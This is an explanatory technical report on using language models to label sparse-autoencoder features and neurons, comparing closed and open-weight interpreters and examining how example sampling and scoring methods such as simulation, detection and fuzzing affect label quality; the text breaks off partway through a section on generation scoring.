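# Using language models to describe learned features: closed and open-weight interpreters, and how to check their labels

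## What is a learned feature, and why is a language model asked to describe it?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. A neural network does a large amount of arithmetic using weights, which are settings learned from training data rather than written by programmers. Researchers can follow every step of the arithmetic and still not know why it produces a given behaviour. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* opens with this problem. One response is to break the network into parts and write down what each part does.

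A single model has hundreds of thousands or millions of learned features, too many for people to describe by hand, so since 2023 researchers have used language models to write the descriptions. Some of these language models are commercial products that outsiders can use only through a company's service, while others are open for anyone to download and run. The choice affects how exact the descriptions are and how much they cost.

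### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed.

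A *neuron* is one of these numbers in the feed-forward block, also called an MLP, that every layer contains. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define it as one of the block's intermediate dimensions. The network computes the neuron's activation at a token by taking a weighted sum of the incoming vector and applying a simple nonlinear function. In some networks the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two ends can track different things. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, show a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that they label "West/East coast", with passages about Portland and Puget Sound at its negative end.

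That neuron is fairly tidy, but many are not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network has more things to represent than neurons, so it represents each thing with a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The overlaps do little harm as long as most of the things are absent from most texts, because two that share neurons then rarely appear together.

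Bricken and colleagues also argue that mixed neurons would arise even without superposition. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and is trained on four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly on A but splits its probability evenly among three tokens on the rest, so its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because it gives the lower loss.

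### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

If a network stores what it represents in combinations of neurons, the combinations are the thing to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find them. Its input is the vector $x$ of $n$ activations that the first network produces at one token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two halves as

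$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It compares $x$ with $M$ learned patterns, one for each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets weak matches to zero. The resulting $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, are the activations of the SAE's features.

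The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from the few features that are active. It is easier to read as a sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has one fixed vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its *decoder direction*. When the feature is active, the decoder multiplies $d_i$ by the feature's activation and adds the result to the total.

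Most autoencoders squeeze their input into fewer numbers. Here $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the pressure comes from sparsity instead. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ fixes how much error one fewer active feature is worth. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce the sparsity. McDougall and colleagues give every feature its own learned threshold. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, keeps only the 50 or 100 largest activations at each token in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

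Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to a layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 features from it in detail, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and HTTP requests. Features can be narrower than a reader would guess. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes one that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the network's activity mainly made "s" less likely as the next token. The feature was inactive on many apostrophes, though, and two others were active on some of those, one in words like "they'll" and the other in words like "wouldn't". The label "apostrophes" would fit all three features, so it wouldn't tell them apart.

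An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations using few active features at a time, so its features may not match anything a person would name. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a feature as a number that varies with the input, and a concept as what a natural-language description picks out. It calls a feature interpretable if its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. A description is therefore a hypothesis about which concept a feature's values follow, and it can be wrong.

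The same holds for neurons. Choi and colleagues define a feature as any function from a network's internal state to the real numbers. That definition covers both SAE features and single neurons, and this report uses *learned feature* in the same broad sense. Researchers still study neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and using them avoids having to train an SAE. The drawback is that neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated triggers. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), methods that force a single description onto such a neuron produce vague generalisations.

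### More features than people can label

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. SAEs multiply that number. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with about 16,000 and about 262,000 features for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and SAEs with a million features for some layers. *Qwen-Scope* provides 81,920 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B.

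The one careful measurement of a human annotator's speed comes from Choi and colleagues' comparison of human and machine labels, in which an expert described 100 neurons in six hours, or 3.6 minutes each. The table uses that pace for each collection and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Collection | Learned features | Hours at 3.6 minutes each | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gemma 3 layer, narrow SAE | 16,384 | 983 | 0.5 |
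| One Gemma 3 layer, wide SAE | 262,144 | 15,729 | 8 |
| All neurons of Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 27,525 | 14 |
| All 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B | 5,242,880 | 314,573 | 157 |

The figure for Llama doubles if the annotator treats the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately, as Choi and colleagues did in their automatic labelling. The 3.6 minutes come from one person and one network, and SAE features might take more or less time than neurons. Still, no plausible correction would let a research group label the larger collections by hand, and the work starts again whenever someone trains a new SAE.

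### Subject, interpreter and scorer

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project, used language models in three roles. The *subject model* is the network under study, in this case GPT-2 XL, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that was then four years old. The *interpreter* (called the "explainer" in the paper) writes the descriptions. The *scorer* grades each description by using it to predict how the feature will behave on other text. GPT-4 served as both interpreter and scorer.

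Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. Such passages are the neuron's *activating examples*. GPT-4 received them with the activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from that description alone, and the researchers scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

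OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or better. Human contractors still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. More capable interpreters scored higher, which gave reason for optimism, but scores fell as the subject model grew.

Part of the trouble was that a single neuron could respond to citations, HTTP requests and Korean, which no short phrase covers. SAE researchers soon used the method both to label their features and to test whether those features were easier to interpret than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues adopted it within four months, again with GPT-4 as the interpreter. Among the first five features in one of their SAEs, the label "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a label about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55,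 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no label at all. On average, their features scored well above the alternatives they tried in the early layers of the subject model, but barely above them in the last. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, later built an open-source version of the whole pipeline and also found that SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons.

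The same model can fill more than one of the three roles. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and scored them. Choi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the subject and trained one copy of it to write descriptions and another to score them.

### Closed and open-weight models

Outsiders can use a *closed model* only by sending text to its owner's service and getting text back. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models are examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) define *open-weight models* as systems whose parameters anyone may download and adapt. Examples include Llama, Gemma and Qwen-Scope's subject models. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model, record its activations and train it further.

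Researchers need access to the subject model's weights, because without it they have no activations to describe. Companies that own closed models can study their own, but everyone else needs an open-weight subject. OpenAI, for example, has trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Anthropic has trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The interpreter can be a closed model as long as it works from activating examples, which are plain text. Some methods instead insert the feature's own vector into the interpreter's residual stream and ask it to describe the feature, which requires access to the interpreter's weights. A closed model can also score a description by answering yes or no to whether a passage fits it. But the form of Bills and colleagues' grading that takes less compute depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its prompt, and Paulo and colleagues note that providers of the leading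 closed models withhold these.

Researchers have mostly used closed interpreters. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf covers fourteen studies in which a language model wrote the descriptions, and for twelve of them it lists only closed models in that role.

### What people do with the labels

The simplest use of these descriptions is search. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page, part of a public catalogue of features, lets visitors search the descriptions for a topic and look at the matching features.

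Search often leads to *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. In the notation of *Qwen-Scope*, the researcher replaces the hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. In one case, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen Team ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer and found feature 6159, a Chinese-language feature, near the top. They suppressed it, and the stray Chinese disappeared. The ranking gives only index numbers, so the researcher also needs to know what feature 6159 responds to.

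Circuit analysis requires many labels. It aims to trace how features in earlier layers activate features in later ones and ultimately produce the output. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, is unreadable until its nodes are labeled. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label them. The interpreter is given each feature's activating examples, the prompt under study, and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses.

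The last use, auditing, has the most at stake. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped to detect safety problems in its largest models before and after deployment, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo already lets visitors examine safety-relevant features in Gemma 3 27B. An auditor who relies on a label needs it to be right about where the feature is inactive as well as where it is active. Choi and colleagues found this problem when they used their labels in a tool for inspecting Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the neurons labelled as being about the Bible were also active on unrelated text.

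## How does the interpreter get from examples to a description?

An interpreter that works from activating examples has no other information about the feature, so the choice of examples limits what the description can cover. Delphi, Paulo and colleagues' open-source library from the AI research group EleutherAI, is a widely used implementation of this method.

### From ten million tokens to one line

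Paulo and colleagues ran each subject model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public corpus for training language models, in blocks of 256 tokens. At every token they recorded which SAE features were active and how strongly. For each feature they then chose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, about two pages of text in total. The active tokens could be anywhere in the passage.

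Their software puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists the strength of each one after the passage. Here is a shortened input for a made-up feature:

```
Example 1: by the time he sat down the tea had gone <<cold>>
Activations: ("cold", 9)

Example 2: leave the loaf to <<cool>> on a rack for an hour
Activations: ("cool", 8)

Example 3: after the rate rise the housing market <<cooled off>>
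Activations: ("cooled", 3), ("off", 2)
```

In their instructions, Paulo and colleagues describe the interpreter as a careful researcher investigating patterns in language. They explain the brackets and the numbers, and ask for a concise description of what the examples share. The interpreter may ignore uninformative examples. It should summarise the pattern rather than list the important words, give only one description, and not mention the brackets. A few solved cases show the format. In one, the marked phrases are English idioms, and the answer describes them as common idioms in text with a positive tone.

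The last line of the reply has to begin with a fixed tag. The software keeps that line as the description.

For the made-up feature, a good reply would be something like "things getting colder, or markets calming down". If the prompt included only the first two examples, "food and drink going cold" would be a sensible reply but too narrow.

Real labels vary a good deal in how specific they are and how well they score. One of them, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", has a detection score of 0.95. The detection score is the share of passages that a scorer correctly sorts into active and inactive using only the description, so guessing gives about 0.5. Another label, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", would fit almost any English sentence and scores 0.68.

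### How much do the details of the prompt matter?

Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 each token on its own line with its activation beside it. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, objected that this format takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard for a person to follow. They tried four formats that keep the text intact. The shortest puts square brackets around the most active tokens. Summary leaves the text unmarked and lists those tokens after it. The longest uses brackets, a list and activation values, and is close to the format Paulo and colleagues later adopted. The new formats cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to between 886 and 1,360, depending on the format.

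With GPT-3.5 as the interpreter, all four formats beat the original. Summary raised the average correlation between predicted and true activations from 0.17 to 0.21. Five team members, who didn't know which format had produced each description, rated Summary 4.3 out of 5 and the original 3.5. With GPT-4, a stronger interpreter, Summary and the original both had a correlation of 0.17 and a rating of 4.4, so the main benefit of the more readable layout was that it used fewer tokens. Current interpreters are far more capable than GPT-4 was, so layout probably affects their descriptions even less.

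Paulo and colleagues varied other parts of the prompt but kept Llama 3.1 70B in both roles. The table gives median scores. Fuzzing is like detection, except that the scorer judges whether the brackets in a passage are around the right tokens.

| Prompt | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Random description, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10 examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20 examples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
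| 40 examples (standard prompt) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 60 examples | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Standard prompt without activation strengths | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Standard prompt with chain of thought | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Going from 10 examples to 40 raises the detection score by 0.03, and another 20 examples don't raise it further. Leaving out the activation strengths lowers it by 0.01. These effects are small compared with the differences between features. With the standard prompt, the middle half of the features have detection scores from 0.63 to 0.85.

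Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, also found modest gains from more examples. One of their measures, clarity, tests whether text written to fit a description activates the feature more than ordinary text does. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, clarity rose from 0.56 with 5 examples to 0.60 with 50. Adding five solved cases to the prompt raised it more, from 0.53 to 0.60, but further cases added almost nothing. Word-and-number pairs worked slightly better than brackets (0.59 against 0.57), although Puri and colleagues note that this contradicts Choi and colleagues' finding.

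*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses brackets instead of numbers to show activation strength in a prompt for a model that judges whether a feature has a single meaning. One kind of bracket marks the most active span, which the model should treat as the main evidence. A second kind marks other tokens with activations above a threshold.

*Chain of thought* means that a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The interpreter lists up to five of the marked words, notes what the examples have in common, and then writes a description. Paulo and colleagues found that chain of thought took significantly more time and compute for little or no gain, and left it out of their main experiments. In an earlier test in July 2024, EleutherAI found that it made descriptions vaguer because the interpreter focused on irrelevant information.

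The solved case about idioms suggests how that can happen. In its chain-of-thought version, the worked reasoning starts with common idioms, then includes a check for missed patterns and a note that the examples convey positive sentiment. That may be true of the three examples but unrelated to what activates the feature. Both tests used Llama models from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models, which have much more training in this kind of reasoning.

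### Strong examples give narrow labels

A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has full coverage but poor specificity, because it also includes every "stop" on which the feature is inactive. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" includes only cases where the feature is active, but it omits "won't stop". Which mistake an interpreter makes depends heavily on how the researcher samples the activating examples.

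The simplest way to choose examples is to take the passages with the highest activations. A researcher can also draw at random from all the passages on which the feature is active, or sort those passages by activation strength into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw the same number from each.

These rules produce very different prompts because strong activations are rare. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total. At that rate, a random sample of 40 passages would contain, on average, fewer than one of the strongest. They also found that the strongest examples often look clean and suggest a coherent pattern, while the weaker ones look different and much noisier. Showing the interpreter only the strongest examples makes its task easier but leaves out most of what the feature does.

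In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, descriptions written from the strongest examples had a median detection score of 0.72, against 0.74 for those written from random or decile samples. On fuzzing, the scores were 0.73 for the strongest examples, 0.76 for random samples and 0.77 for decile samples. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better for rejecting passages where the feature was inactive, but worse for recognising passages where it was weakly active, and their accuracy fell faster as the activations weakened.

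The scoring method favours the broader descriptions. Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each decile of activation strength. EleutherAI had already remarked that an interpreter should score higher when its examples resemble the test passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only strong activations would not have revealed the weakness of the narrow descriptions. The lead of 0.02 is therefore partly a result of how much weight they gave to weak activations.

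Two of their features show how much an individual description can depend on how the examples are sampled. Both come from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features per layer.

The first is feature 209 in layer 8. Given the feature's strongest examples, the interpreter labelled it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, whether a physical barrier, a chemical solution or a store of computer data. This label scores 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the interpreter wrote a clumsier label: words associated with separation in space or time, such as buffers, zones and cushions, or else "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series. That label scores 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing.

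Buffy the vampire slayer is unrelated to chemical buffers, but both names start with "buff". The feature seems to follow this spelling at least partly, and its strongest examples happened to share a meaning as well. The label may therefore have missed many of the passages that activate the feature. Active and inactive passages were equally common in the test, so if all the mistakes were on active passages, a score of 0.74 means that the label missed 52 of the 100 active passages.

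For feature 293 in layer 32, the interpreter wrote a better label from the strongest examples than from random examples across the whole range. The strongest examples led to a label about food and events with food, often mentioning leftovers, eating, serving or storing, which scores 0.89 on both tests. Given the random examples, the interpreter wrote that the active tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. Those words are very common in English, and the label's detection score of 0.54 is hardly better than guessing.

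Broad sampling raised the detection score by 0.19 for the buffer feature, whose weak activations extended its pattern, and lowered it by 0.35 for the food feature, whose weak activations obscured it. Neither change is visible in the average difference of 0.02. A researcher who saw only the strongest examples would have had no warning about Buffy, and one who saw only the random examples might have dismissed the food feature as meaningless.

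Researchers have not settled on one way to choose the examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reused the EleutherAI pipeline, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the interpreter, but used the 40 strongest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combined up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range.

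In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B five examples from each quarter. They compared its descriptions with existing ones from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had worked from different inputs. When interpreters receive different examples, a narrower label from one may reflect its examples rather than the model. To compare closed and open-weight interpreters fairly, researchers have to give them the same examples.

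### What forty short passages leave out

A feature that never fires in the corpus gets no description. In the SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% of the features in each layer, or nearly 20,000, never fired in the 10 million tokens. Another 15% were active on no more than 200 tokens. The smaller SAE for the same model, with 16,000 features, had about 10% below that threshold. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

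When they switched to the Pile, another public text collection closer to that training data, the share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 1%. For features that did fire, median detection was similar with the Pile (0.76) and RedPajama-v2 (0.74). In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) also found more features with at least one activating example in the Pile than in Wikipedia, 258 against 215 for the small model Pythia-160M.

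A corpus can also mislead the interpreter by covering only part of what a feature responds to. If someone ran the made-up cooling feature over a collection of recipes, even careful sampling would yield a label about food. Feldhus and Kopf point out more generally that descriptions are limited to the concepts in the underlying dataset.

The length of the text also limits what the interpreter can describe. The SAE was trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but the pipeline processes text in blocks of 256. With the longer stretches, the share of silent features in RedPajama-v2 fell from 15% to 5%, so some features evidently need more than 256 tokens of context to fire. Each example then shows the interpreter only 32 of the block's tokens. If a feature fires when a name reappears after a page's absence, its examples would show forty different names, with nothing to reveal what they had in common.

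Paulo and colleagues expected their method to describe features that depend on distant text poorly, and left them for later work. Longer passages would require either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive interpreter. Modest changes to passage length made little difference to their scores, but this would be expected if most features depend on nearby words.

The position of the active token also matters, because the subject models process text from left to right and a feature's activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. If the active token is third in the passage, the interpreter gets only two tokens of the preceding context that could have caused the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by building each example from the active token and up to 32 tokens before it.

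The standard prompt also contains no passages on which the feature is inactive. The unmarked words in each example give some hint of what doesn't activate the feature, but the interpreter gets no similar passages that would show where the pattern stops. Kim and colleagues describe two features in Gemma 2 9B that illustrate this. One is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", while the other is active on "state". An interpreter working from the first feature's examples would have no evidence of the exception, because "state" would be missing from them. A researcher using Kim and colleagues' tool noticed it only by comparing the two features.

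Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand the descriptions that Delphi produced for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the interpreter. They rejected 19 of them, or 38%. Seven did not fit the range of the feature's activations. Another seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would say next. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words for a pattern the researchers could state in 14. Two were plainly wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

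Kim and colleagues studied 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three specialists each judged about a hundred by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this method, 45 to 51% of the features had good descriptions. Most of the others were classed as noisy activation, a category for features whose examples show no coherent pattern. The classifier's judgements were unreliable, but in the manual judgements the specialists also chose noisy activation more often (61 times) than they blamed the interpreter for missing a pattern of spelling or context (20 times).

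That evidence suggests that the problem is usually the SAE and that a better interpreter or prompt would not help much. But the specialists were also looking at activating examples, so a feature whose trigger lies outside the passage would look just as patternless to them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their effect on the output may need their own category.

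## How is a description scored?

Most scores come from a prediction test, in which the scorer sees only the description and some text and predicts where the feature is active. The researcher knows the answer from running the subject model, so the grading is automatic. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends testing on passages the interpreter did not see, because otherwise a label that fits only the passages it saw could score well.

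A description's score depends heavily on the details of the test. One example is EleutherAI's feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 1,000 passages in a collection of 100,000 contain the word "stop". It follows "don't" in 60 of them and "won't" in 40, and the feature is active only on those 100 passages. The table shows the scores for one label that is too broad and one that is too narrow.

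| Measure | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: active passages that fit the label | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Precision: fitting passages that are active | 100 of 1,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Correlation, all 100,000 passages | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Correlation, 50 active and 50 random passages | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy, all 100,000 passages | 0.995 | 0.80 |

Recall measures coverage, and precision measures specificity. The narrow label scores much better on correlation over the whole collection. If half the test passages are active, correlation makes the broad label look almost perfect, because 50 random passages will seldom include more than one "stop". Many detection tests use balanced accuracy, which favours the broad label even when computed over the whole collection.

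Researchers ran into this problem early. Bills and colleagues' 2023 paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the descriptions were too broad.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues' method is called simulation. The scorer gives each token a number from 0 to 10, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and these predictions $\hat{a}_t$, over all the tokens of all the test passages together:

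$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. A perfect prediction gives $r = 1$, and a prediction unrelated to the true activations gives about 0. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scorer needs the right pattern of strong and weak activations but not the right scale.

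To score well in simulation, a description must lead to predictions of the right tokens and roughly the right relative strengths. Simulation also takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually run it on a small test set that mixes the feature's strongest passages with random ones. This "top-and-random" sampling raises the score of the broad label in the table, because a scorer that marks every "stop" will be right on all the strong passages, and the test set will rarely include a counterexample.

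Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect on neurons and similar units from vision and language models. They paired each unit with its correct label, then randomly doubled the number of inputs that counted as fitting the label, which should lower a sound score. Correlation on an ordinary sample fell for 99.9% of the units, but correlation on a top-and-random sample fell for only 60%. In a second test, on units whose function they already knew, correlation on an ordinary sample separated correct labels from incorrect ones better than any other measure they tested. It scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, against 0.66 for the top-and-random version. The weakness of simulation scores therefore comes mostly from the choice of passages, and the formula itself is good.

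Because the simulation score pools all the tokens, a description can also earn a fair score by identifying the right passages, even if it is vague about the tokens within them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had released. GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16. Chen then built a predictor that assigns each passage's true average activation to every token in it, and this predictor reached 0.29.

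### Why cheap simulation needs token probabilities

There are two ways to get the predictions. In the token-by-token method, the scorer writes out a number for each token in turn. In the all-at-once method, the prompt lists every token of the passage with a placeholder where its activation would go. The scorer reads the prompt once. At each placeholder it has a probability $p_t(k)$ for each possible number $k$, and the software takes the average:

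$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_t(k)$$

Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating one feature on 100 passages with this method takes the scorer about 105,000 input tokens and 5 output tokens. Simulating it token by token takes 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens, while detection takes 17,000 and 240.

The placeholders are part of the prompt, so this method needs probabilities for prompt tokens. A service may return probabilities only for the tokens its model writes. The leading closed services did not return them for prompt tokens in 2025, so anyone without a local model had to simulate token by token. Surprisal scoring, described below, also needs prompt-token probabilities, because it measures how probable a passage in the prompt is.

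The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this restriction but doesn't settle whether it still holds everywhere. In a paper dated December 2026, Chen ran the all-at-once method on an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and did not test any current closed language model as a simulator. Chen also used Jev, a closed commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a list instead of writing text. Jev supplied the same kind of average, but through a separate question for each token, with ten possible levels as answers. Closed services can therefore offer what simulation needs. For general-purpose closed models, a researcher should plan on using an open-weight scorer unless the service's documentation shows that it supports simulation.

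### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should let a scorer predict whether the feature is on or off. In their detection test, the scorer sees five passages at a time, in random order, and answers 1 (on) or 0 (off) for each.

A common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected}\right)$$

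With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, this score equals the share of correct answers. Some researchers report a related figure, the *AUC*. If the scorer gives each passage a number, the AUC is the probability that a random active passage gets a higher number than a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

A description does well on detection if it picks out the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about which token activates the feature. Detection is poor at catching labels that are too broad. If a feature is active on one passage in a thousand and its label fits twice as many passages as it should, the label wrongly accepts about one inactive passage in a thousand, which lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005. In Oikarinen and colleagues' doubling test, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of the units.

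Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Most of their features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive passages rarely contain the relevant word. Testing on such passages cannot show whether a feature responds to "stop" in general or only to "stop" after certain words. That requires hard negatives, such as passages with "please stop" or "bus stop".

Fuzzing, the test with bracketed tokens, checks whether a label fits specific tokens rather than a whole passage. EleutherAI's first version used seven active passages from each tenth of the activation range, with brackets around the active tokens in five and around randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The scorer should accept a passage only if every bracketed token fits the label. In one solved example from Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the label is about positions in American football, and the brackets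 are around "defensive" and "to the". The right answer is 0, because "to the" is not a position.

Fuzzing worked poorly at first. In July 2024 EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, failed badly on the wrongly marked passages, perhaps because the task was too hard for it. The way the software places the marks can also reveal which passages are wrong. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, where the wrong passages had 3.6 marks on average and the right ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so this scorer had apparently not been relying on it. Even so, a high fuzzing score means little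 until someone compares it with the score of such a rule on the same items.

Fuzzing and detection can give opposite results for the same description. Feature 2 in layer 8 of the large Gemma 2 9B SAE has a label about verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone. It scores 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature is active on the "is" in phrases such as "is technically correct syntax". In the fuzzing test, "is" was in brackets, and the scorer accepted the passage because "is" is a linking verb. The detection test has no brackets, so the scorer has to decide whether the whole passage is the kind that activates the feature, and linking verbs are very common. It rejected the passage about syntax and accepted an inactive one that ended "is better in the long run". Both scores are needed to show that the label describes the right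 type of token but is nearly useless for identifying the context.

### Surprisal and embedding

A good description of a passage should make the passage easier to predict. Paulo and colleagues' surprisal score uses this idea. For a passage $x$ and a description $z$, they measure

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the passage and $\tilde{z}$ is an empty stand-in description, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference should be larger for active passages than for inactive ones, and the score is the AUC of that comparison. The scorer in this case is a base model, meaning one without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

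This method suits descriptions of something that runs through most of a passage, such as its subject or style. The description of the "stop" feature helps predict one word in 32, and its accidental effects on the other 31 could easily hide the benefit. Paulo and colleagues think they could improve the set-up.

Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model turns the description and each passage into vectors, and the software ranks the passages by how closely the direction of their vectors matches the description's. The score is again an AUC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion was not significantly better. They suggest using the method for a quick first pass to separate badly described features from well described ones, because a hundred passages take only about 4,000 tokens.

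Embedding scoring ranks sentences by overall similarity of meaning, so it works poorly for features that respond to a single function word. For example, one feature is active on words like "plus", and its label describes logical operators and conjunctions. The label scores 0.73 under simulation, because the scorer correctly finds "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit plus installation. The embedding score is 0.43, because the sentence contains a conjunction but does not resemble a description of conjunctions.

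### Generation and purity

All the methods so far start from existing text. In generation scoring, a language model writes new passages to fit the description, and the researcher runs them through the subject model to see whether the feature becomes active. The score can be the share that succeed. Puri and colleagues' clarity score compares the written passages with ordinary ones instead:

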